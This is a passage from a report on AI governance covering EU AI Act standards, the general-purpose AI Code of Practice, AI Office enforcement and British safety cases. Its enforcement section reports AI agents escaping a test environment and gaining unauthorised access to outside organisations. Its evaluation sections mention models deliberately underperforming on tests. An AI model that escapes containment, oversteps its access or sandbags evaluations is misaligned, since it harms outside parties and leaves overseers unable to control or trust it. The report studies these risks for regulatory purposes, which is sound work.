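| 14, human oversight | Let a recruiter understand, disregard or override the ranking | prEN 18229-3 |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate" level of each, and declare the accuracy | prEN 18282 (cybersecurity) |
| 17, quality management | Run documented procedures for all of this | EN 18286, in force |

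Some of these duties are harder than they look. To find out whether the tool treats ethnic minorities worse, the company needs to know which applicants belong to one, but data protection law generally forbids using such information. Article 4a, added in 2026, permits its use to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and requires the company to delete the information afterwards. Human oversight is also difficult, because a recruiter who receives the top 20 of 2,000 applicants can override the ranking but will probably never open the other 1,980 CVs.

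The company must then show that it has met the requirements, a step called conformity assessment. For hiring software, Article 43(2) lets the company do this itself. Under Annex VI, it checks its quality management, examines its technical file, and confirms that it built the tool as the file describes.

Some other systems need a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems such as facial recognition can require one, and even then the makers may assess the systems themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards. AI in a product covered by a separate safety law, such as a medical device, goes through that product's usual assessment. There too, a manufacturer can sometimes avoid an outside check by following harmonised standards that cover every requirement.

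Finally, the Lyon company signs a declaration of conformity (Article 47), adds the CE mark (Article 48) and registers the tool in an EU database (Article 49). It must keep the technical file for ten years, monitor the tool in use and report serious incidents. Authorities can demand the file later and can fine the company for a breach, up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the CE mark is the company's own statement, and the law does not require anyone outside the company to test the tool before it goes on sale.

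The AI Act specifies the subjects a company must cover, whereas California's SB 53 largely lets a developer choose what to promise. Technical standards are supposed to define what counts as covering the AI Act's subjects properly.

### Who writes the standards

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write the AI standards. CENELEC handles electrical engineering, and CEN handles most other fields. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. Its members come from organisations in more than 20 countries and include businesses of all sizes, researchers, consumer groups and other NGOs, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation that lists the committee's secretary as a contact.

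EU law also supports four European organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. Small Business Standards runs the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on widening participation. Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work and advise on the law, but they have no vote and do not draft the standards.

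A draft normally becomes a harmonised standard in six steps:

1. The Commission sends a formal request, and the standards bodies accept it.
2. A working group in JTC 21 writes a draft and tries to reach consensus on it.
3. In a public enquiry, anyone may comment through a national standards body.
4. The national standards bodies vote on the final text.
5. The Commission checks the text against the act and its original request.
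6. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption begins.

Member states and the European Parliament can object even after citation, and the Commission may then restrict the standard's effect or withdraw the citation.

By July 2026 JTC 21 had published 18 documents and had 35 more in progress. Only EN 18286, the quality management standard, had completed all six steps by late October. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

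### Why the standards were late

The Commission made its first request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records in an October 2026 update that the committee missed that deadline and a later one. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that European standards take six years on average, so the first deadline, which allowed less than two, was probably unrealistic. The request also came more than a year before the final act, so the experts began work while the law could still change.

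The committee gives other reasons in its presentation: the standards were complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. When about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

The committee could not simply adopt international standards either. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, described a management system for AI, but the Commission judged it unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk was fundamentally different. Such management standards mainly cover risks to an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act covers risks to other people. A hiring tool that unfairly rejects thousands of applicants might pose little risk to the company selling it. ETUC (2024) reported that JTC 21 also declined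 to develop two key standards jointly with the international bodies.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed that if the public enquiry on a draft standard went well, they could skip the final vote and deal with any comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They called the measure exceptional and temporary. It saves time, but a standard could take legal effect before its drafters have answered known objections.

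### The delay and the fallback

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Rules for the uses in Annex III, including hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers cited the missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities among the reasons for the delay.

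The postponement may matter for longer than sixteen months. If the Lyon company puts its tool on the market before December 2027, it can generally keep selling that version without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Software companies update their products often, so many tools will lose this exemption quickly, but companies still have some incentive to launch early and avoid major changes.

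As a fallback, Article 41 of the act lets the Commission write its own *common specifications* if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, for instance because it neglects fundamental rights. The Commission can do so only if no suitable harmonised standard is available or expected within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. A company that departs from them has to show that its own solution is at least as good.

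The missed deadlines met at least one of these conditions, but the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no plans to use the power yet. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps fill gaps with guidance, which carries no presumption of conformity. So when the experts were late, the EU postponed the legal duties rather than write the technical rules itself, which strongly suggests that its method depends heavily on the committee.

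### Who decides what is fair?

Critics object that some of the choices left to the committee are political. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 400 of the men and 300 of the women are suitable. A tool that shortlists all the suitable applicants and no others makes no mistakes, but it selects women at three-quarters of the rate for men (30% versus 40%). To equalize the rates, it would have to reject suitable men, shortlist unsuitable women, or do both. The definition of "suitable" may also reflect an employer's past prejudice.

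In 1978, American agencies adopted a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates as a sign of discrimination. The AI Act contains no such number. If a European standard sets one, the people who write it will decide how to weigh equal outcomes against equal treatment of suitable candidates; otherwise, each company will decide for itself.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), written while the act was being negotiated, argues that the law would give such decisions to bodies without the expertise or legitimacy to make them. The British research institute interviewed members of JTC 21 and found that most of the committee's experts worked for companies. Civil society groups struggled to take part because the work was slow, opaque and dominated by industry. The institute acknowledges that it spoke to only a few people. Unver's *From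 Technocracy to Democracy* reaches a similar conclusion about the finished act, arguing that its standards favour technical expertise and market integration over public participation.

The European Commission defended the system in its reply to the Ombudsman. It argued that translating law into technical specifications takes industry knowledge, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. It said that banning experts with a conflict of interest, as it does in its own advisory groups, would exclude the people who build AI systems. It also cited a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

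The survey is weaker evidence than it appears. A count of members doesn't show who attends most meetings or writes most of the text, and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. The committee's membership list names the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer, so outsiders cannot easily check either side's claim. The public enquiry is a better argument for the defenders, because it at least lets opponents of a draft record their objections.

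### Two rulings from the EU's Court of Justice

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard because such a standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has cited it, even though a private body wrote it. An Irish builder had bought crushed stone for a youth centre in Dublin, and pyrite in the stone swelled and cracked the building. A harmonised standard covered this kind of stone, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret it. The ruling makes it harder to justify withholding standards from the public, which would be reasonable if they were only private advice.

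*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) concerned access to that law. Two non-profit groups had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, including some on toy safety, and the Commission had refused on copyright grounds. The court found an "overriding public interest" in disclosure, Euronews (2024) reported. The court left copyright in standards in place, but free access threatens part of the income that standards bodies earn from selling them.

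Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, relied on both rulings when it complained to the Ombudsman about JTC 21 in 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes. The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect before citation, so the 2024 ruling did not apply to it or to the minutes. It added that CEN and CENELEC hold these papers and that releasing preparatory material would harm their commercial interests. The legal distinction is reasonable, but it gives the public a right to read a standard only after the committee has made the important choices.

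The European Ombudsman saw the development of AI standards as more than a technical exercise. Its *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* noted that the standards bodies would face "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights. The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026). Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for the Commission to improve transparency. The outcome gave critics some support for greater openness but allowed the committee to continue its work.

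### What a standard can prove

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the new standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. If the Lyon company follows it, an inspector can find out who approved the training data, which tests the staff ran and what they did about complaints. These records are useful evidence because a company without them could easily overlook a serious bias. But a well-organised company can still document a tool that rejects good candidates because of the schools they attended.

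EN 18286 mostly covers how a company organises itself, because Article 17 does too, but other standards could provide stronger evidence of safety. Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing drafts, standards should include reproducible tests and set requirements for the product's design and properties rather than the company's competence or resources. A standard that specified a set of test CVs and a maximum difference in error rates between groups would fit these criteria well. The drafts on bias and data may come closer to measuring harm. Even then, a pass would apply only to the conditions of the test, and a tool that works fairly on French engineers might not work fairly on Polish nurses.

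The law accounts for this limit. Under Article 82, an authority that finds a system dangerous can order the company to take action even if the system complies with the AI Act. The court ruled similarly in *James Elliott* that the presumption in favour of stone made to the standard did not oblige an Irish judge to find it fit for purpose in a dispute over a sale. In both cases, compliance settles a regulatory question, but somebody can still bring evidence that the product does harm.

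### How German is the method?

JTC 21 looks much like the consensus-seeking committees that Jasanoff describes in Germany. Organised interests negotiate a common text, and outsiders see little of the process. The Commission calls standardisation "consensus-based". There is also a historical connection, since West German safety law relied on the standards of a private body, DIN, before the EU adopted its New Approach.

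Unlike the German committees, which get their authority from balanced membership, JTC 21 has no fixed balance between interests. Unions and consumers have seats, but the national standards bodies hold the final vote, and the Commission has declined to impose rules on composition. It is also hard for others to retrace JTC 21's reasoning, as the German ideal requires, because its minutes are private and its code of conduct restricts naming who said what.

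The structure of the EU explains its reliance on technical standards at least as well as a German tradition does. Its governments needed a way to let products be sold across borders without agreeing on every detail, and they passed the AI Act largely under their power to build a single market. AI therefore came under a system designed for products. This fits the prediction that new regulators inherit older forms of proof, although here they inherited them from EU institutions rather than from any one nation.

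A shortage of public testers can explain at most part of the EU's reliance on standards, because the EU uses the same method for toys and lifts, which European laboratories test routinely. Industrial interest explains more, since self-assessment is cheap for companies, their staff help to write the standards, and the Digital Omnibus gave them more time to comply. But the delay in the standards also hurt companies, because a firm benefits from the presumption of conformity only if it has a standard to follow. The Commission had not even requested standards by October 2026 for the most capable general-purpose models, which come under a separate chapter of the act.

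## What must a frontier developer show the EU AI Office?

A committee can write a standard for testing a hiring tool because the tool has one purpose. A frontier model has no fixed purpose, and may help one user draft a tenancy letter and another work towards a nerve agent. The AI Act therefore covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter. No harmonised standard existed for the duties in that chapter when they began in August 2025, and a code of practice took the place of one.

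### Which models count

The heaviest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, which comes from the most advanced capabilities and could cause damage across the EU, for instance to public health or security. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it (California's threshold is ten times higher). A common rule of thumb puts this number at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly above the EU threshold.

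The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, but it has to supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because very many people use it. The threshold makes it easy to decide which developers must produce evidence, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

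Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open-source ones. Developers must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

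### A code in place of a standard

The Commission appointed independent experts to write the details. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups commented on drafts. According to the experts' statement, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website about the act, the work took nine months, far less than a European standard usually takes. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, was one of the chairs for the safety and security chapter. The law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern all general-purpose models.

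Until a harmonised standard appears, a developer may use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that it complies with the act. But the Code warns that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so it carries less weight than a presumption of conformity.

### From a list of risks to a model report

If the developer in the nerve-agent example has signed the Code, it begins with a document describing how it manages risk, called a framework, and then works through the chapter's steps.

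**Identifying risks.** The developer must consider four risks, whatever its model does: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks and write scenarios showing how each one could lead to harm.

**Setting acceptance criteria.** For each of the four risks, the developer defines measurable tiers based mainly on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. One tier might be helping a trained chemist past a hard step, and the next might be guiding a novice through the whole process. The developer must explain which safeguards each tier calls for and why the remaining risk would be acceptable, with a safety margin in case the tests missed something. The Code sets no maximum risk. The developer must set its criteria in advance, but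 it has until two weeks before launch to approve its framework, and it may revise the tiers later if it records the reasons.

When running evaluations, testers must try at least as hard to draw out a dangerous capability as the criminals in the scenario would, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. The developer then estimates the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate can be a single word such as "moderate".

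A developer's safeguards must withstand people who try to break them, and the developer must also protect the model's files against theft. Under the Code, the attackers it must plan for include a group about as capable as ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. A foreign intelligence service could have many more hackers and much more time and money.

**Independent evaluation.** Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is "similarly safe" to an earlier model or the developer searched early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer may go ahead without them but must account for the extra uncertainty in its decision.

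**Filing a model report.** The report has to justify the decision to release the model and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. This requirement is valuable because a developer that relies on sixty hours of resistance to attack would have to state its background assumption about how long a criminal would keep trying. But most of the critics Longino has in mind will not see the full report, since the public gets at most a summary.

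The report must also include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If the model refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests, five random samples would have only about a 5 per cent chance of including any of the ten failures. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it would need about 260 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

| What the AI Office receives | When |
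|---|---|
| The framework | Within five working days of the developer approving it |
| The model report | By launch, or up to 15 working days later if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith and has an interim report |
| Updates on the developer's most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| A first report on a serious incident | Within 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

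This process does not require the AI Office to approve the model before launch. If the developer judges the risk acceptable and files on time, it can start selling the model.

### Borrowing evidence from an earlier model

To avoid repeating every test for a slightly altered model, the Code lets a developer rely on a "safe reference model". This is either a model that has completed the full process and whose report the AI Office has received, or one that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The developer must know the reference model's internal details and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

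The new model is "similarly safe" for a particular risk if it creates no materially different way for the harm to happen, its scores on quick benchmarks are at most negligibly higher than the reference model's, and nothing known about its design or safeguards is expected to materially increase the risk. The developer can then skip the outside evaluation for that risk. If the model passes for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates and the published summary.

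A model that sets new records in chemistry could not qualify for the exemption for chemical weapons, so the exemption should rarely help with the most worrying releases. But older models can serve as references without having gone through the Code's process. Small increases could also add up if each model became the reference for the next, because the Code compares a new model with its reference, not the first model in the series. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

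### Who signed

About two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said other parts were harmful to innovation and the copyright rules were an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

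Meta refused to sign the code of practice, but it still has to meet the act's requirements by other adequate means. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in their own way would get. Refusing to sign therefore mostly affects the form of the evidence a company provides.

### How the AI Office can challenge the evidence

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92) and order corrective measures (Article 93), according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also fine a developer, with the same ceiling as for high-risk systems. For a company with a turnover of €20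 billion, the 3 per cent limit is €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

The AI Office may test a model to check compliance only where the information it has gathered is insufficient. It may also test to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from its scientific panel.

Once the European Commission decides to test a model, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request access to the source code, the model's *weights* (the trained parameters) and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can make the developer switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch what the testers try. It may appoint outside experts, after considering any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. That rule protects independence but could exclude some of the best testers,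 because much of their experience comes from working for developers.

In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and it finds that the developer appears to have broken the act. Washington did not have to find a violation before it withdrew Fable 5 in June. Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must give the developer its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to reply. The developer's outside lawyers and experts can normally read the whole file, apart from internal documents and a few exceptional secrets. Anthropic had no such right to see the classified evidence in the Pentagon case.

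The scientific panel has 60 members, with no more than three from any one country, according to the European Commission. It can send the AI Office a *qualified alert* if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model should be in the systemic-risk category but isn't. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert needs a simple majority and can lead to information requests, an evaluation or a designation. Three people who led the drafting of the Code, Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, sit on the panel. They know better than almost anyone what the Code's vague phrases were supposed to mean, but may be slower than outsiders to conclude that the Code itself is at fault.

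### The first months of enforcement

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

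Two incidents that summer gave the AI Office a harder case. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. Reporting duties are of little use to the AI Office if it learns of incidents only when the public does.

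On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their house in order, and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly linked a recall to particular incidents before. The panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October.

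OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). A developer that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer can face a fine. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

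Some lawyers doubt that the act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Signatories to the Code accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before launch, but a company's promise in a voluntary code may not extend the Commission's legal powers. If the lawyers are right, the EU's evidence rules have a serious gap, since a capable agent can do damage outside a laboratory before it goes on the market.

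Up to early December, the AI Office had reportedly requested information but had not fined a developer or ordered a model withdrawn. Four months is a short time for a new regulator. These requests show that the Office will reject a weak file, but they don't yet show how it judges a strong one.

### Getting hold of Mythos

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 by September 2026, after Brussels negotiated for access, according to The New Indian Express (*EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). The talks took five months, and ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM (*Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Euronews reports that selected partners had received Mythos 5 three months before ENISA did (*The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months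 later*, 2026).

According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen had said that access would become compulsory, where necessary, once the AI Office's powers took effect in August. Access came five weeks after they took effect, so the new powers may have helped. But Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos well before then, and the reports describe a negotiated arrangement with the agency rather than an order under Article 92. The delay may have had more to do with terms and security than with unwillingness.

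The law might not have compelled access anyway. The act applies to developers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A developer that gave a model only to American partners could argue that it had not placed it on the EU market. EU officials could then find it hardest to examine the most dangerous models, which companies hold back for safety reasons.

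Europe depends on the US government as well as on developers for access to models and test results. The American export controls in June also applied to European testers. *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Euronews, 2026) records the response from Brussels, which could object but could not restore access. The Code also lets a developer redact parts of a model report if its own country's national security laws require it. American agencies now run classified tests of models' hacking ability, so the AI Office could receive a model report that omits the most relevant results.

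### Do developers mark their own work?

Some critics of the Code object that developers still choose the level of risk they will accept. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) go further in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, arguing that the EU has adopted the industry's way of seeing the problem. They use another of Jasanoff's concepts, the *sociotechnical imaginary*, which she developed with Sang-Hyun Kim. It means a shared public vision of a desirable future that science and technology could bring about. Oleart and Flores Moleón compared the AI Act, the Code and a set of 2019 ethics guidelines, asking, for example, who each text makes responsible and whether it treats AI as a problem or a solution.

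They found that the 2019 guidelines treated ethics as a continuing debate that included citizens and the environment. In the Code, trust depends on whether a company can describe, measure and audit its model. They conclude that large technology companies have become co-authors of their own regulation, and that questions about who benefits from AI have turned into questions about documentation. EU officials sometimes talk as if they agree. At the launch, Virkkunen said, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the code is aligned with their needs," as quoted in AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

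Oleart and Flores Moleón overstate parts of their argument. They write that the Code does not address environmental impact, but it lists the environment among the risks developers should consider, though not among the four compulsory ones. A close reading of three texts can reveal an assumption but not who introduced it. Independent experts led the drafting, and Meta rejected the Code, which it probably would not have done if the text simply gave the industry what it wanted.

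The narrower objection about acceptance criteria is harder to answer. The AI Office has no published threshold to compare with the level of risk a developer accepts. A defender can reply that nobody has an agreed figure for tolerable risk, and that the developer must at least justify its choice to a regulator that can reject it. But while the AI Office can show that a developer's reasoning is careless or that its tests were too easy, it has much less basis for objecting when the reasoning is careful and the accepted risk is too high. Companies that want to compete also have a reason to choose criteria that their next model will meet.

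### Is it worth the effort?

Kaplan makes the opposite complaint, and other companies share his concern. Google signed the Code but warned that it and the act could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend important parts of the act for two years. The work is considerable. A signatory must test with the latest methods, keep reports current, store documentation for ten years and answer the AI Office's questions, though there is no proof that any of this prevents a disaster.

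*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a late draft of the Code with what leading companies were already doing voluntarily. A measure that only repeats existing practice adds little to a large developer's compliance costs, but it also adds little safety beyond making the practice harder to abandon. The objection that compliance is expensive is more persuasive for a small company that crosses the threshold, although the Code lets small firms file less detailed reports.

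The benefits are uncertain partly because model reports are confidential. Even one case in which the AI Office made a developer delay a launch or repair a safeguard because of something in its report would justify much of the burden the Code imposes. If the Office found nothing in dozens of reports, the public could not tell whether the models were safe or the reports were written to reveal as little as possible. Published summaries of what the Office challenged would help settle the dispute without exposing the safeguards.

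### European style or too few testers?

Several features fit what scholars describe as a European style. The developer has to give reasons that an official can retrace, which is close to the German ideal of *nachvollziehbar* argument. Many participants commented on the rules, and nationality limits balance the expert panel. Above all, the law starts with documents and lets the AI Office test for compliance only when those documents fall short. Lawmakers chose that order in 2024, before they could know how many testers the AI Office would have.

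California and New York also rely on developers' own frameworks, so the form of the evidence is not especially European. The EU differs in that its regulator receives a full model report, can reject it, and can then ask for the weights. The EU also has rules about switching off a developer's logs, which it would not need if its regulator relied only on documents.

Lack of capacity explains more of what has happened since August. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and they have to cover every major developer in the world. But the five-month wait for Mythos was an access problem that more staff would not have solved. Industrial interest is also a plausible explanation, because most developers with the heaviest duties are American, though Mistral is subject to the same rules.

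The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic do not show whether tradition or limited capacity led it to ask for information rather than examine the models. When the voluntary documents proved inadequate, the Office asked for more information, which is the step the law puts first and the least demanding one for a small unit. If the Office gets more testers and a developer's answers still leave it in doubt, its choice between examining the model itself under Article 92 and sending more questions would be better evidence of tradition's influence.

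## What part do expert judgement and safety cases play in Britain?

A developer that signs the EU's Code has to justify releasing its model. Since the 1990s, British law has similarly required oil platform operators to write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. British researchers have done much of the work of adapting safety cases to AI, but no British law requires AI developers to write one.

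### From a coal mine to the North Sea

In 1949 the Court of Appeal decided *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a claim over a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. Mine owners had to keep their roads secure unless this was not "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith said the phrase required weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. An owner could omit a precaution only after showing a "gross disproportion" between the two. The Coal Board lost because it had not shown one.

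Suppose an offshore platform operator could spend £1 million a year to cut the annual chance of an explosion that kills 100 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. On average this would prevent 0.09 deaths a year. At £2 million per death prevented, the benefit is worth £180,000 a year, so the precaution would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under *Edwards*, the operator has to pay unless it can persuade a regulator or a court that a cost 5.6 times the benefit is grossly disproportionate. No statute sets the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so that is a matter of judgement.

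The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 extended the "reasonably practicable" test to most workplaces. It set general goals and left employers to work out how to meet them. An employer accused of breaching one of its general duties has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. In the 1980 benzene case, the American Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the government.

Britain still regulated offshore oil largely through detailed rules and government inspection until the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988 the night shift on that North Sea platform restarted a pump without knowing that the day crew had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 men died. Government inspectors had visited only weeks earlier and had missed the weaknesses in how such information was passed on. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every operator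 submit a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Regulations made in 1992 bar operators from running a platform until the HSE has accepted its safety case.

Britain has had no comparable platform disaster since, but this is weak evidence that safety cases work, because such disasters were already rare and equipment also improved. It is more certain that safety cases shifted the burden of proof from the inspector, who had previously had to find faults, to the operator, who now had to explain why no serious ones remained.

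### A safety case for an AI model that cannot hack

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) showed how a developer might argue that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. Four of its seven authors worked at AISI. The template consists of *claims* about the world, *evidence* that supports them, *arguments* for why the evidence is good enough, and *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence.

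The developer starts with a broad claim that nobody could test directly and divides it into narrower ones. At some point the developer has to replace a claim about the real world with a claim about a test. The table shows one branch of the template from top to bottom.

| Step | Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk | All the steps below, plus monitoring for new kinds of attack | A new kind of attack does harm before anyone can respond |
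| Risk model | The model cannot make a technical non-expert as good as a "cybersecurity apprentice" at attacking critical national infrastructure | Research on attackers and review by outside experts | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| Proxy tasks | Poor results on two sets of hacking puzzles would show this inability | Trials of how people at each skill level score | The developer chose puzzles that the model does badly |
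| Test result | The model's help did not bring the non-expert up to the apprentice's score | Scores and an independent review | The testers made a mistake or misread the results |
| Effort | The testers drew out the model's full ability | Records of their work, and extra training of the model on similar tasks | Attackers have better data, or the model underperforms on purpose |

A *risk model* here combines an attacker, a method and a target. The developer tests the easiest risk models first, on the theory that an AI model that cannot help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a hard one. This is a reasonable starting point, but some AI models do better at a hard task than at a simple one.

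The puzzles are *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. One set tests finding weaknesses and the other tests exploiting them. The template contains no results from a real model, so the following figures are hypothetical. Apprentices with a search engine solve 40 per cent of the puzzles, while non-experts solve 10 per cent alone and 25 per cent with the model's help. The developer's claim holds because the non-experts still score below the apprentices, even though the model has more than doubled what they can do. Whether the claim holds therefore depends as much on where the developer sets the threshold as on the score.

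Goemans and colleagues assumed several claims without supporting them, including that they had listed all the ways testers might underestimate a model. They also worded the top claim as "no unacceptable cyber risk" because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a numerical limit reliably. This makes Asquith's scales hard to use. An oil operator can use decades of records to estimate how often valves fail, but nobody has comparable records of criminals using AI to attack a power station.

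Safety cases were designed for machines specified in advance. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that engineers discover what an AI model can do only after training it, and that its behaviour can change with a new prompt, further training or an update by an outside supplier. A safety case for a frontier model may therefore be out of date before its review is finished.

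### Putting a number on confidence

In the 2024 template, each claim is either true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggested that later versions attach a probability to each one. If a top claim needs six supporting claims, each 95 per cent likely to be true and independent of the others, the chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. If the claims are not independent, the chance can be anywhere from 70 to 95 per cent. A false supporting claim leaves the top claim unsupported, though it doesn't make the model dangerous.

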